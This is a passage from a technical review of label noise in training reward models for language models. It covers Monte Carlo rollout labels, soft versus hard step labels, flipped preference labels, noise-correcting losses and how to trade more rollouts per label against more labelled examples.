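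Flawed reasoning affects Monte Carlo labels in two ways. First, the solution being labelled may reach the correct answer through an invalid argument. Once the solution has stated that answer, nearly every rollout will repeat it, so the last step gets a label of 1. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which treats a solution with a correct answer as fully correct if the model usually solves the question.

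The second concerns rollouts that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning. Suppose that 60 percent of rollouts from a step reach the correct answer, but 30 percent of those use invalid reasoning. The soft label converges to 0.6, although only 42 percent of rollouts are sound solutions. Drawing more rollouts makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise but doesn't reveal how many solutions are sound. To measure that, a person or a model has to check the reasoning.

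### Should a step label mean correctness or future success?

All of these count as errors if a label is meant to show whether a step is correct, but many researchers want it to show something else. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts the correctness definition but notes that other work defines a PRM as a model that estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

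Zhang and colleagues argue that PRM labels should measure correctness. They distinguish PRMs, which should judge the current step deterministically, from value models, which predict future success. On this view, a soft label of 0.6 for a valid step is wrong, and many such labels make it harder for a PRM to learn the difference between good and bad steps. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that a step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues the solution, so a label that changes with the model can't be measuring correctness.

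Math-Shepherd instead defined a step's quality by its probability of success, and *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) likewise trains a PRM to rank steps by that probability. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which make a series of decisions to reach a goal, and rewards both the chance of eventual success and the progress made by each decision.

| What happens | If the label means correctness | If it means this completer's success rate |
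|---|---|---|
| The completer repairs a wrong step | Label too high | Accurate |
| The completer guesses the answer | Label too high | Accurate |
| The completer fails after a correct step | Label too low | Accurate |
| Two completers give different labels | At least one label is wrong | Expected |

The right-hand column applies to soft labels, apart from sampling error. Hard labels measure neither quantity well. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate required for a positive label, using eight rollouts, their PRMs got worse at both choosing answers and finding errors. Of the rules they tried, labelling a step positive if any rollout succeeded worked best, despite its false positives.

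Sometimes a label is meant to depend on a particular model. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model's confidence to match the rate at which a fixed policy answers correctly from the information available. This label describes what that policy can do, so it should change if the policy changes. For the same reason, a success rate can be wrong if it comes from the wrong model. Math-Shepherd's PRM, for example, was trained on rollouts from a 7-billion-parameter completer but used to choose among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, which may have had quite different chances of success from the same steps.

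Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the most developed case against labelling steps for correctness. They argue that the goal is a correct final answer, and a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds one. But they don't want to reward the success rate itself, because it mixes the merit of the latest step with the merit of everything before it. In one of their examples, choosing by success rate keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and drops one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position.

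They solve this by rewarding progress, which is the success rate after a step minus the success rate before it. They measure it with a separate completer they call the prover. If the prover is so strong that it succeeds from anywhere, or so weak that it almost always fails, progress is close to zero for good and bad steps alike. This resembles the conclusion of Ding and colleagues about matching the completer to the problem. But Setlur and colleagues want a prover that separates the policy's useful steps from its useless ones, and some provers weaker than the policy can do this.

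In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, replacing outcome reward models with progress rewards made search more than 8 percent more accurate and reinforcement learning more than 6 percent more accurate. This is good evidence that step rewards can be useful without measuring correctness. It doesn't show that progress rewards beat correctness labels, because outcome reward models score only whole solutions.

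The choice also affects how a PRM's scores should be used. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score predicts the final outcome, the last one is already based on the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked better for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum worked better with labels from humans or an AI judge. A developer who wants to know where a proof went wrong still needs correctness labels, because the predicted chance of a correct final answer can stay high after an invalid step.

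Rewarding progress makes sampling error a bigger problem, because each reward is the difference between two estimates. With eight independent rollouts before the step and eight after it, and success rates near 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.25. Both changes in Setlur and colleagues' example, the loss of 0.05 and the gain of 0.20, are smaller than that. Halving the standard error would take 32 rollouts at each point.

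## What does a reward model learn from noisy labels?

Developers train a reward model on a very large number of steps or answers, each with one label. Unless the model memorises individual examples, it gives similar scores to steps that look alike, and each score settles near the average label for steps of that kind, so random errors in single labels largely cancel. The average depends on the type of label, so models trained on soft labels, hard labels and preferences learn different things even with unlimited data.

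### The targets of soft and hard labels

Suppose a reward model gives a step the score r, and the step's label is L. Under squared loss, the penalty is (r − L)². A soft label has mean p and variance p(1−p)/K, so the average penalty over all the labels that the program might have drawn is

(r − p)² + p(1−p)/K

The second term does not contain r, so no choice of score can reduce it, and the penalty is lowest at r = p. The other common choice is cross-entropy, which penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. Its average is

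−p log r − (1−p) log(1−r)

The slope of this expression is (r − p)/(r(1−r)), which is negative when r < p and positive when r > p. The minimum is therefore again at r = p, so the target is the same for any number of rollouts K.

Using few rollouts slows learning. With K = 8 and p = 0.5, a single soft label has a standard error of 0.18. If the model treats 100 such steps alike, the average of their labels has a standard error of 0.018, which is small enough to learn from. Averaging reduces the noise much less for a rare kind of step, which has only a few examples in the training set.

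For hard labels, the derivation is the same, with 1−(1−p)^K in place of p. At K = 8, a step with p = 0.1 has a target of 0.57, and more training data only brings the score closer to 0.57. The formula rises with p, so it keeps the steps in order, but it greatly changes the gaps between them. Steps with p = 0.02 and p = 0.1 have targets of 0.15 and 0.57, while steps with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 have targets that differ by less than 0.004.

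A developer could try to undo this by solving the formula for p. That works poorly near the top of the scale, where small errors in the score cause large errors in p. A score of 0.99 corresponds to p = 0.44 and a score of 0.999 to p = 0.58, and few reward models are accurate to the third decimal place.

### Flipped preferences

Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a label records which of two answers is better. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability q that the first answer is labelled better depends only on the margin, the first answer's score minus the second's. Training on many comparisons moves the margin towards log(q/(1−q)), so a q of 50 percent gives a margin of zero and a q of 90 percent gives a margin of 2.2.

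Now suppose a random error reverses each label with probability f. The first answer wins if it truly won and the label stayed, or if it lost and the label flipped. Its new probability is (1−f)q + f(1−q), which simplifies to

(1−2f)q + f

Randomly flipping a fraction f of the labels shrinks the distance between the better answer's win rate and one half by the factor 1−2f. As long as f is below 0.5, the better answer still wins more often than not, but by a smaller margin.

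| True preference (q) | Margin, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Label noise shrinks the largest margins most. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a response that everyone prefers wins only 80 percent of its comparisons, so no margin can exceed 1.39. The shrunken margins are also no longer additive. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. After 20 percent of labels are flipped, these margins become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of scores fits all three exactly.

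When a program creates preferences by comparing two estimated success rates, it flips the label more often when the true rates are close. With eight rollouts per step, comparing steps with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 gives the wrong winner in 31 percent of the comparisons that don't tie, while comparing 0.3 and 0.8 almost never does. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this kind of noise by flipping labels more often when two items are close in strength, and treats it as more realistic than flipping all labels at the same rate.

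This pattern harms the ranking less than one would expect from its error rate, because the better step still wins most of the time. But the margins depend on the number of rollouts, K, as well as on quality. For the pair with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the better step wins about 69 percent of untied comparisons with eight rollouts and 89 percent with 64, so the learned margin rises from 0.8 to 2.1 although neither step has changed.

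Theory also suggests that close pairs are the difficult ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret, the reward lost by choosing the answer that the model scores highest instead of the best one. In general, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the learned reward. If the best answer is rarely close to its rivals, the exponent rises from one third towards one. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and close to 0.001 in the second. A reward model with the same error does better when preferences are clear, because small errors then rarely change which answer scores highest.

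### When errors do not average out

These derivations assume that the model cannot fit each label separately. In practice the program draws each label once and stores it, so a second pass over the data repeats the same errors. A large enough model can lower its training loss by memorising the stored labels, and its score for a training example then approaches L instead of p. With yes-or-no labels, the loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, so the model becomes confident in the errors it has memorised.

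Errors in fixed labels need not ruin training if there are enough examples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons, each given a random label that was drawn once and then kept. Of these labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise, but only with more comparisons.

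Uneven noise is a harder problem, because averaging more examples of the same kind does not help if most of their labels are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average gave a higher score to the reply labeled as worse.

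They then asked GPT-4 to judge pairs from the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4 percent of the pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. If GPT-4 is roughly right, f is about 0.84 in the lowest group, so 1−2f is negative and a reward model trained on those labels learns the reverse of the true order. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest margins did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved them. GPT-4 is an imperfect reference, but a low average flip rate for the whole set would clearly have hidden the reversed labels in the lowest group.

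The same experiments also showed overfitting on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. Training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to surface patterns in the text. Label smoothing, which counts each label as correct with weight 1−α and as wrong with weight α, helps prevent this. The loss on any single label is then lowest at a finite margin, 2.2 for α = 0.1, and a larger margin does not lower it further. However, smoothing also moves the target from q to (1−2α)q + α, the same average effect as flipping a share α of the labels. It therefore shrinks the margins further and does not correct existing flips.

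### Soft and hard labels in the Qwen tests

The derivations suggest that soft labels should be better, since they have the right average and keep more information. Zhang and colleagues tested this with K = 8. They first trained two PRMs on the same large set of Monte Carlo labels, one with hard labels and cross-entropy, the other with soft labels and squared loss. They trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K.

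| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Correct GSM8K solutions accepted | Correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65.5 | 40.2 | 90.2% | 28.0% |
| Soft | 64.4 | 40.2 | 93.3% | 29.2% |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 | 95.3% | 87.3% |

Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven problem sets, on which a majority vote scored 66.2. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions with accuracy at accepting correct ones. On Olympiad problems, both Monte Carlo PRMs reported an error in about 70 percent of the solutions that had none. This would be expected if they had learned the completer's success rate, which is low on hard problems even after a correct step. The soft and hard versions did almost equally badly, so the cause was probably the success rate that both labels are based on, not how it was rounded.

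In a later test, Zhang and colleagues compared the two label types on 3 million samples and again found little difference. They then applied consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and an AI judge place the first error at the same step. Both kinds of PRM improved when trained on the remaining 1.5 million samples, but hard labels did substantially better than soft ones in best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench.

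On the 3 million unfiltered examples, they tried every threshold for a positive label from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that stricter thresholds made their PRMs worse.

Zhang and colleagues argue that hard labels did better because eight-rollout estimates have high variance and because a PRM should judge whether a step is correct, not whether it will lead to success. The difference between correctness and success probably explains more than the variance does. For a correct step with p = 0.5, the soft target is 0.5 and the hard target is 0.996, so the hard label's bias happens to move the target towards the correct label of 1. For a wrong step with p = 0.1, the same bias raises the target from 0.1 to 0.57, further from the correct label of 0.

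Filtering removes much of that second problem. If the completer repairs a wrong step and the hard label becomes 1, the judge will often disagree about where the error is, and the filter removes the solution. The judge has therefore in effect checked the hard labels that remain, while the soft labels on the same steps still vary with the difficulty of the problem. The test on filtered data shows that checked hard labels are good training data for judging correctness, but not that hard labels are better estimates.

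Variance may still play some part. At p = 0.5, the variance of a hard label is about one eighth that of a soft label, because nearly every batch of eight contains a success. At p = 0.1, the hard label's variance is more than twenty times the soft label's. If most steps have high success rates, hard labels vary less on most of the data. But sampling error should average out over millions of examples, so it is unlikely to explain a large difference by itself.

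The way the PRM's scores are used also matters. In their standard set-up, Zhang and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores. A correct solution with p = 0.8 at every step would score 0.33 with five steps and 0.11 with ten. Hard targets are almost exactly 1 at each of these steps, so they don't penalize length in this way. The two PRMs in the first test also had different loss functions, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the labels alone.

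A simpler explanation for the threshold result is that Zhang and colleagues initially discarded all steps after the first one labelled 0, so one false negative removed the rest of a correct solution. In the earlier example of a correct ten-step solution with p = 0.3 throughout, requiring two successes instead of one raises the chance of at least one false negative from 45 to 95 percent. The stricter rule catches more repaired mistakes, but it damages far more correct solutions to hard problems.

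These results apply to eight rollouts and to tests of correctness or answer selection. With many more rollouts, false positives would reduce the hard label's advantage. A developer who wants to predict the completer's success rate should still use soft labels.

### Flip experiments on preference models

The flip formula predicts that random errors should leave rankings mostly intact while reducing confidence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran an early test of this on language models in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed a growing share of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped. The predicted probabilities, however, clustered around 0.5.

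"Unaffected" is a little too strong. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the models kept 93 to 95 percent of their peak accuracy on the UltraFeedback data set, but only 79 to 93 percent on HH-RLHF. These percentages make the loss look small because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model with a peak accuracy of 70 percent kept 79 percent of it, its accuracy would be about 55 percent, and it would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

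In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two kinds of reward model for a single pass over HH-RLHF, with up to half the labels flipped, and measured margins as well as accuracy. For the smaller model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. Its average margin fell much faster, halving with 16 percent flipped. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved at 33 percent.

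By the flip formula, a margin should halve at f = 0.25 for nearly equal answers and earlier for clear preferences. DeBERTa's results fit this, but Gemma's margins shrank less than the formula predicts. The formula describes a model fully trained on unlimited data, so it may not accurately predict the results of one pass through a finite dataset.

The rankings changed more than the accuracy did. With 10 percent of labels flipped, DeBERTa ordered about 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes must have cancelled out, with some pairs becoming right as others became wrong. Large, confident errors did not become more common, so the model was losing confidence overall rather than learning a reversed preference.

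Wu also concentrated the flips on particular pairs. Reversing the 30 percent with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it largely intact. The first result may not carry over to noisy comparisons of rollout estimates, even though their errors also gather among close pairs. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas independent sampling noise reverses fewer than half, so most labels on close pairs are still correct.

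In a third experiment, reported in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on preference labels graded from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing some of the labels with random values from the same scale. They then tested the model on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | Share of preferences reversed |
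|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.532 | 43% |

The last column follows from the scale, because three of the seven possible values point the wrong way for any label that isn't a tie. Replacing a label at random is therefore less than half as damaging as flipping it, and the experiment with 75 percent replacement is comparable to the earlier ones with about 30 percent flips. At 50 percent replacement, accuracy fell much more on difficult chat comparisons (from 0.728 to 0.636) than on safety questions (from 0.897 to 0.878).

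Moving labels by a single level did much less harm. Afsharrad and colleagues got averages between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a moderate preference, but it can't reverse the preference. The run with every label moved scored highest, slightly above the clean result, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance.

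### Noise that differs between samples

Most flip experiments use one error rate for the whole data set. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, studied labels on single answers, such as likes, with error rates that vary from answer to answer. They write μ for the chance that a truly good answer gets a bad label and ν for the chance that a truly bad answer gets a good one. If an answer is good with probability q, the chance that its label is good is

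(1−μ−ν)q + ν

With μ = ν = f, this is the earlier flip formula. The formula preserves the order of the answers if they all have the same error rates, but can reverse it if the rates differ between answers. An answer with q = 0.8, μ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1 gets a good label half the time. An answer with q = 0.6 and both error rates at 0.05 gets one 59 percent of the time, so the worse answer has the higher target. With more data, the model would learn this reversed order more reliably.

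Their first theorem shows that if an answer's label is wrong with probability ρ, the average training loss is 1 − ρ times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one. Answers with high error rates therefore pull the model towards their wrong labels.

If the developer knows μ and ν, a corrected loss can remove the bias. For example, if both are 0.2, the correction takes 1.33 times the loss against each given label and subtracts 0.33 times the loss against the opposite one. When the true label is "good", four fifths of the given labels are right and one fifth are wrong, so on average the losses against "bad" cancel and only the loss against "good" remains. The correction also increases variance, because it divides by 1−μ−ν, which gets small when errors are common.

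Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to work out the error rates. Pan and colleagues used clean labels for 5 percent of the training data to estimate the error rates for each answer. They compared the results on clean test data by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
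|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each answer (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement comes from using separate error rates. The policies that Pan and colleagues then trained with CleanRM through reinforcement learning also scored higher on three safety benchmarks. The main limitation is that the noise was partly artificial. Pan and colleagues corrupted clean labels at rates derived from another reward model's predictions, and these rates may be easier to estimate than those of real annotators or completers. Training could also run for up to 600 passes, so the uncorrected model had more opportunity to memorise errors than Wu's single-pass models.

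Pan and colleagues did not test rollout labels, but the formula shows when such a correction could work on these labels. In the hypothetical example from the comparison with human labels, correct steps have p = 0.5 and wrong ones have p = 0.1. With eight rollouts, hard labels have μ = 0.004 and ν = 0.57, so 1−μ−ν is 0.43 and the correction is practical. With 64 rollouts, almost every wrong step gets a positive label, so 1−μ−ν falls to about 0.001 and the correction would multiply the remaining noise several hundredfold.

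### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy on preference pairs measures only whether the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. If flips reduce a margin from 2.2 to 1.05, the pair still counts as correct. Accuracy falls only when the margin becomes small compared with the model's own estimation error. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The model then misorders a pair with a true margin of 0.41 about 9 percent of the time, and shrinking the margin to 0.24 raises this to 21 percent. The chance of misordering the pair with the 1.05 margin stays close to zero. Accuracy on a benchmark made up mainly of clear pairs will therefore change little, even when noise causes many more errors on close pairs.

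The size of the reward margin between responses can matter even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Many reinforcement learning set-ups subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original model, so halving every reward margin has the same effect as doubling that penalty. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so a uniform change of scale would not affect it.

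Margins from different reward models are hard to compare, though, because reward scores have no common unit. Afsharrad and colleagues found that a standard Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, with an average margin of 3.8 in favour of the wrong answer. Their graded model made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5. The drop in the number of errors is easy to interpret, but part of the drop in margin could reflect a smaller scale of scores, since the graded model learns its own thresholds between levels. Dividing each margin by the model's typical margin would have made the comparison fairer.

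Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, can make a reward model trained on noisy labels look better than it is. Shen and colleagues found that calibration error on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30 percent of the labels. The original model had been overconfident, and the noise pushed its predictions towards 0.5. They point out that a model that always predicts the average label would have no calibration error but would be useless for choosing between answers.

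Noise in the test set also distorts evaluation. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped, a perfect model scores 80 percent, and a model that has learned the shrunken probabilities appears perfectly calibrated. Hard labels can make a miscalibrated model look calibrated too. When the completer succeeds from a step one time in ten (p = 0.1), a PRM that gives the step a score of 0.57 would match the frequency of positive labels at K = 8.

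## Is it better to buy more samples per label or more labelled examples?

A reward model averages over similar examples, so a developer can reduce the effect of sampling error either by drawing more rollouts for each label or by labelling more examples. When rollouts are the main expense, labelling more examples is usually better, because each one adds a new step as well as a new rollout. Extra rollouts per label are better when examples are expensive, when single labels are very noisy, or when new examples start to repeat old ones. Few experiments compare the two options directly.

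### A budget formula

Suppose an unlabelled example costs *a* and each rollout costs *b*. An example with *K* rollouts then costs *a* + *Kb*, so a budget *B* buys *M* = *B*/(*a* + *Kb*) examples. Suppose also that the reward model treats all *M* examples as the same kind of step and learns their average label.

That average is uncertain for two reasons. The steps really do differ in their success probability p, so even exact labels would leave some variance V. Each soft label also has a sampling variance of s/K, where s is the average of p(1−p). The variance of the average label is the sum of the two divided by M:

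(V + s/K)/M = (V + s/K)(a + Kb)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives Va + sb + VbK + sa/K, all divided by B. The first two terms don't depend on K. The third rises with K, because the extra rollouts use money that could have bought more examples, and the fourth falls with K. The total is smallest where the slope, Vb − sa/K², is zero:

K* = √(sa/(Vb))

For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 0.083 and s is 0.167. If a new example also costs as much as ten rollouts, K* is √20, or about 4.5. The table shows what a budget worth 18,000 rollouts would buy.

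| Rollouts per label (K) | Examples (M) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,636 | 0.0124 |
| 4 | 1,286 | 0.0099 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.0102 |
| 16 | 692 | 0.0116 |
| 64 | 243 | 0.0188 |

Four and eight rollouts are almost equally good, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of K*. Large errors increase the required budget more. If an example cost as much as 100 rollouts, K* would be about 14, and a developer who drew only one rollout per label would need 2.3 times the budget for the same accuracy.

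Step labels are at the other extreme. In a ten-step solution, each example requires generating one step of the solution, while each rollout requires 4.5 steps on average. With the same V and s, K* is below 1, so one rollout per step is best, and the usual eight would need 2.8 times the budget. This counts only generated text, though. Obtaining problems with reliable reference answers and training on each extra example also take resources, and both raise a.

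A developer can estimate s and V from a small trial with two rollouts per step. The two rollouts disagree with probability 2p(1−p), so s is half the overall disagreement rate. V is m(1−m) − s, where m is the overall success rate. If 80 percent of rollouts succeed and 16 percent of pairs disagree, s and V are both 0.08, and K* is √(a/b). If the reward model can tell good steps from bad ones, V should include only the variation it doesn't explain. For example, if it explains three quarters of the variation in p, V falls to 0.02 and K* doubles.

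The formula is an illustration that assumes soft labels, independent rollouts, independent examples, constant prices and the same K for every label. Steps from the same solution are related, so they aren't independent examples. With hard labels, K also changes the target. A fixed systematic error doesn't change K*, but if it is large, neither more samples per label nor more labelled examples will help much.

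The assumption that error falls in proportion to 1/M may also be wrong. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a synthetic control task. The squared error of the learned reward fell roughly as 1/M^0.96, close to the assumption, but the error in predicting the next state fell only as 1/M^0.11. When error falls more slowly with new examples, improving the labels on existing examples becomes more worthwhile. If M in the formula is replaced by M^0.5, K* in the worked example rises from 4.5 to 7.4, and with M^0.11 it rises to about 24.

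### When the noise bound is indifferent

Timor and colleagues also analysed how much to spend on each reward when training a policy. The policy produces trajectories, complete records of its actions in a task, and the developer pays c to score each one, so a budget of B covers B/c trajectories. Random reward noise with an average of zero adds variance to the training update without biasing it. Their bound on this added variance is proportional to cσ²(c)/B, where σ²(c) is the noise variance at price c. Their Corollary 2 states that the bound is smallest at the price that minimises cσ²(c). They work through three ways noise might depend on price.

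In one case, the noise variance is proportional to 1/c^r, where c is the price of a score. If r is above 1, the product of variance and price falls as c rises, so the developer should buy the most accurate scores available. If r is below 1, the product rises with c, so the cheapest scores are best. If r is exactly 1, the product is constant and the bound is the same at every price.

Plain averaging is this boundary case. K samples cost c = Kb and leave a variance of s/K, so the product of cost and variance is sb for any K. With a budget for 800 judge calls, a developer could score 800 trajectories once each or 100 trajectories eight times each, and the bound on the added variance would be the same.

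The split between samples and trajectories makes no difference in this calculation because the budget counts only scoring, not obtaining trajectories, and the bound covers only the variance added by noise, not the variance that would remain with exact rewards. In the budget formula this means a = 0 and V = 0, which makes K* zero divided by zero. If V is positive and a is still zero, one sample per trajectory is best, because 800 different trajectories give more information than 100. If a is positive and V is still zero, the best K is as large as possible. In practice both are positive, and the best K depends on the balance between them.

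In their second case, the noise variance falls linearly from σ₀² at a price near zero to zero at a price c_max, where the score is exact. The product of price and variance is then zero at both ends and largest halfway between, so moderately accurate scores are the worst purchase. Scores priced near zero look good only because the developer can average over an unlimited number of free trajectories. When a and V are included, the best choice is still at one of the two ends, and exact scores are better if V × c_max is less than a × σ₀². If V and σ₀² are equal, exact scores are worth buying when they cost less than the trajectory.

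In the third case, spending more per score cannot reduce the noise below a floor, so σ²(c) is the floor plus A/c. The product cσ²(c) is then the floor times c, plus A, which rises with price, so the cheapest scores are best. AI judges may fit this case. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, repeated calls accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance and the models' disagreements about individual essays for 14.3 percent. If those disagreements are independent from essay to essay, making eight calls per essay instead of one cuts the combined figure from 22.1 to 15.3, at eight times the price. For the same price, scoring eight times as many essays once each would divide the whole 22.1 by eight. Neither option removes a judge's overall leniency.

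*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a related bound on the sampling error when a developer estimates a policy's average reward from M prompts (the questions or instructions given to the policy) with K sampled answers each. The bound has one term proportional to 1/√M and another proportional to 1/√(MK). Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for having too few prompts. If the total number of answers is fixed, the bound is smallest at K = 1. If each prompt costs a and each answer costs b, the bound for a fixed budget is smallest at K = (a/b)^(2/3), which is about 4.6 when a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer.

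### Older theory on repeated labels and rollouts

Researchers who bought labels from crowdworkers faced the same choice long before language models. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) set separate prices for an unlabelled example and for each label, as in the budget formula. They replaced the true labels in 12 standard classification datasets with simulated ones that were right with a fixed probability, then trained decision trees on the relabelled data.

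Repeated labels help most when single labels are moderately unreliable. If each label is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78 percent of the time. If each is right 90 percent of the time, a vote of three reaches 97 percent and further votes add little. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) describes a similar result from 2014, that relabelling is useful only if worker quality is below a threshold. Developers rarely collect more than three to five labels per example.

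When unlabelled examples are free, the budget formula always gives one label per example. Sheng and colleagues found that this isn't always best. On one dataset, with labels that were right 60 percent of the time, relabelling 100 examples produced a more accurate classifier than using the same number of labels on new examples. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80 percent of the time, labelling new examples worked better, because 50 examples would have been too few to learn from even with perfect labels. They concluded that relabelling can be the better choice once the learning curve has flattened. Decision trees can also divide the data into small groups, where errors probably cancel less than the formula assumes.

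They then made each unlabelled example cost as much as three labels. With labels that were right 60 percent of the time, majority votes over five labels beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage grew as unlabelled examples became more expensive. Soft labels, which keep the split of votes, worked at least as well as majority votes at this noise level, but made no difference when labels were right 80 percent of the time.

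These results apply only partly to rollouts. Sheng and colleagues assumed that every label had the same chance of being right and that errors were independent, so a large enough vote always gave the correct label. With rollouts, the fraction that succeed converges on the completer's success rate, p. If a correct step has p = 0.3, a majority vote over K rollouts becomes more likely to mislabel it as K grows.

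*Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) differs on how K should change with the budget. It analyses a program that uses simulated rollouts to improve a policy. At each of M grid points, the program tries every action K times and records the one with the best average result. Elsewhere, the new policy copies the action recorded at the nearest grid point.

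The policy loses reward if the grid is too coarse or if sampling noise makes the best action hard to identify. The guarantee depends on the larger of these two losses, so an efficient plan keeps them equal. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving both takes four times as many rollouts per action. If values change smoothly, it also takes 2^d times as many positions, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 4 times as many positions in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The number of rollouts per action, K, therefore rises with the budget, but in high dimensions most of the increase in the budget is spent on new positions.

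In the budget formula, K* doesn't depend on B. The two results differ because the formula assumes that errors on similar examples can cancel, while the grid method relies on one label for each region, so labels elsewhere can't correct a wrong one. A reward model is somewhere in between, and closer to the grid method on rare kinds of step.

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis also showed that the program can save many rollouts by stopping at a position once the best action is clear, because giving every position the same number of rollouts wastes most of them on positions where the actions are nearly tied.

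### Experiments that vary K or M

Most published comparisons vary the number of examples, the source of the labels or the choice of examples, and hold K fixed. Wang and colleagues did vary K for Math-Shepherd, but they measured how well the labels matched human ones, not how good a PRM trained on them was.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues, data sweep | K and the number of solutions | Policy and search method |
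| Li and colleagues, random subsets | M and the amount of training | K = 16 |
| Li and colleagues, selected subsets | M, the amount of training and which solutions remain | K = 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, judge against rollouts | Label source | Problems and solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues, humans against rollouts | Label source, problems, solutions and M | Starting model |
| Zhang and colleagues, consensus filtering | M, which solutions remain and, in effect, the label source | K = 8 |

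Setlur and colleagues come closest to a direct test. At several total dataset sizes, they varied the ratio of rollouts per cut to seed solutions, which the program cuts into steps and labels, and trained a PRM on each version. They then used each PRM to guide a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in a search that kept 128 partial solutions at a time.

With small budgets, the search worked better if seed solutions outnumbered rollouts per cut, but with larger budgets the reverse was true. The main experiments used 20 rollouts per cut and produced more than 300,000 labelled steps for each base policy.

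This pattern fits the grid analysis better than a constant K* does. One likely reason is that additional solutions to the same problem become repetitive. The ratio only makes sense if seed solutions are counted per problem, so the sweep probably compared adding rollouts with adding solutions to the same problems, rather than with adding new problems. New problems might have remained the better choice for longer.

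Their progress rewards also needed accurate success rates, since each reward is the difference between two estimates. They converted the policy's success rate p into that of a stronger completer, which gets four attempts and succeeds with probability 1−(1−p)^4. Near p = 0.1, this conversion multiplies a small error in p by about 2.9. A developer who only wants to detect ruinous mistakes would probably need fewer rollouts.

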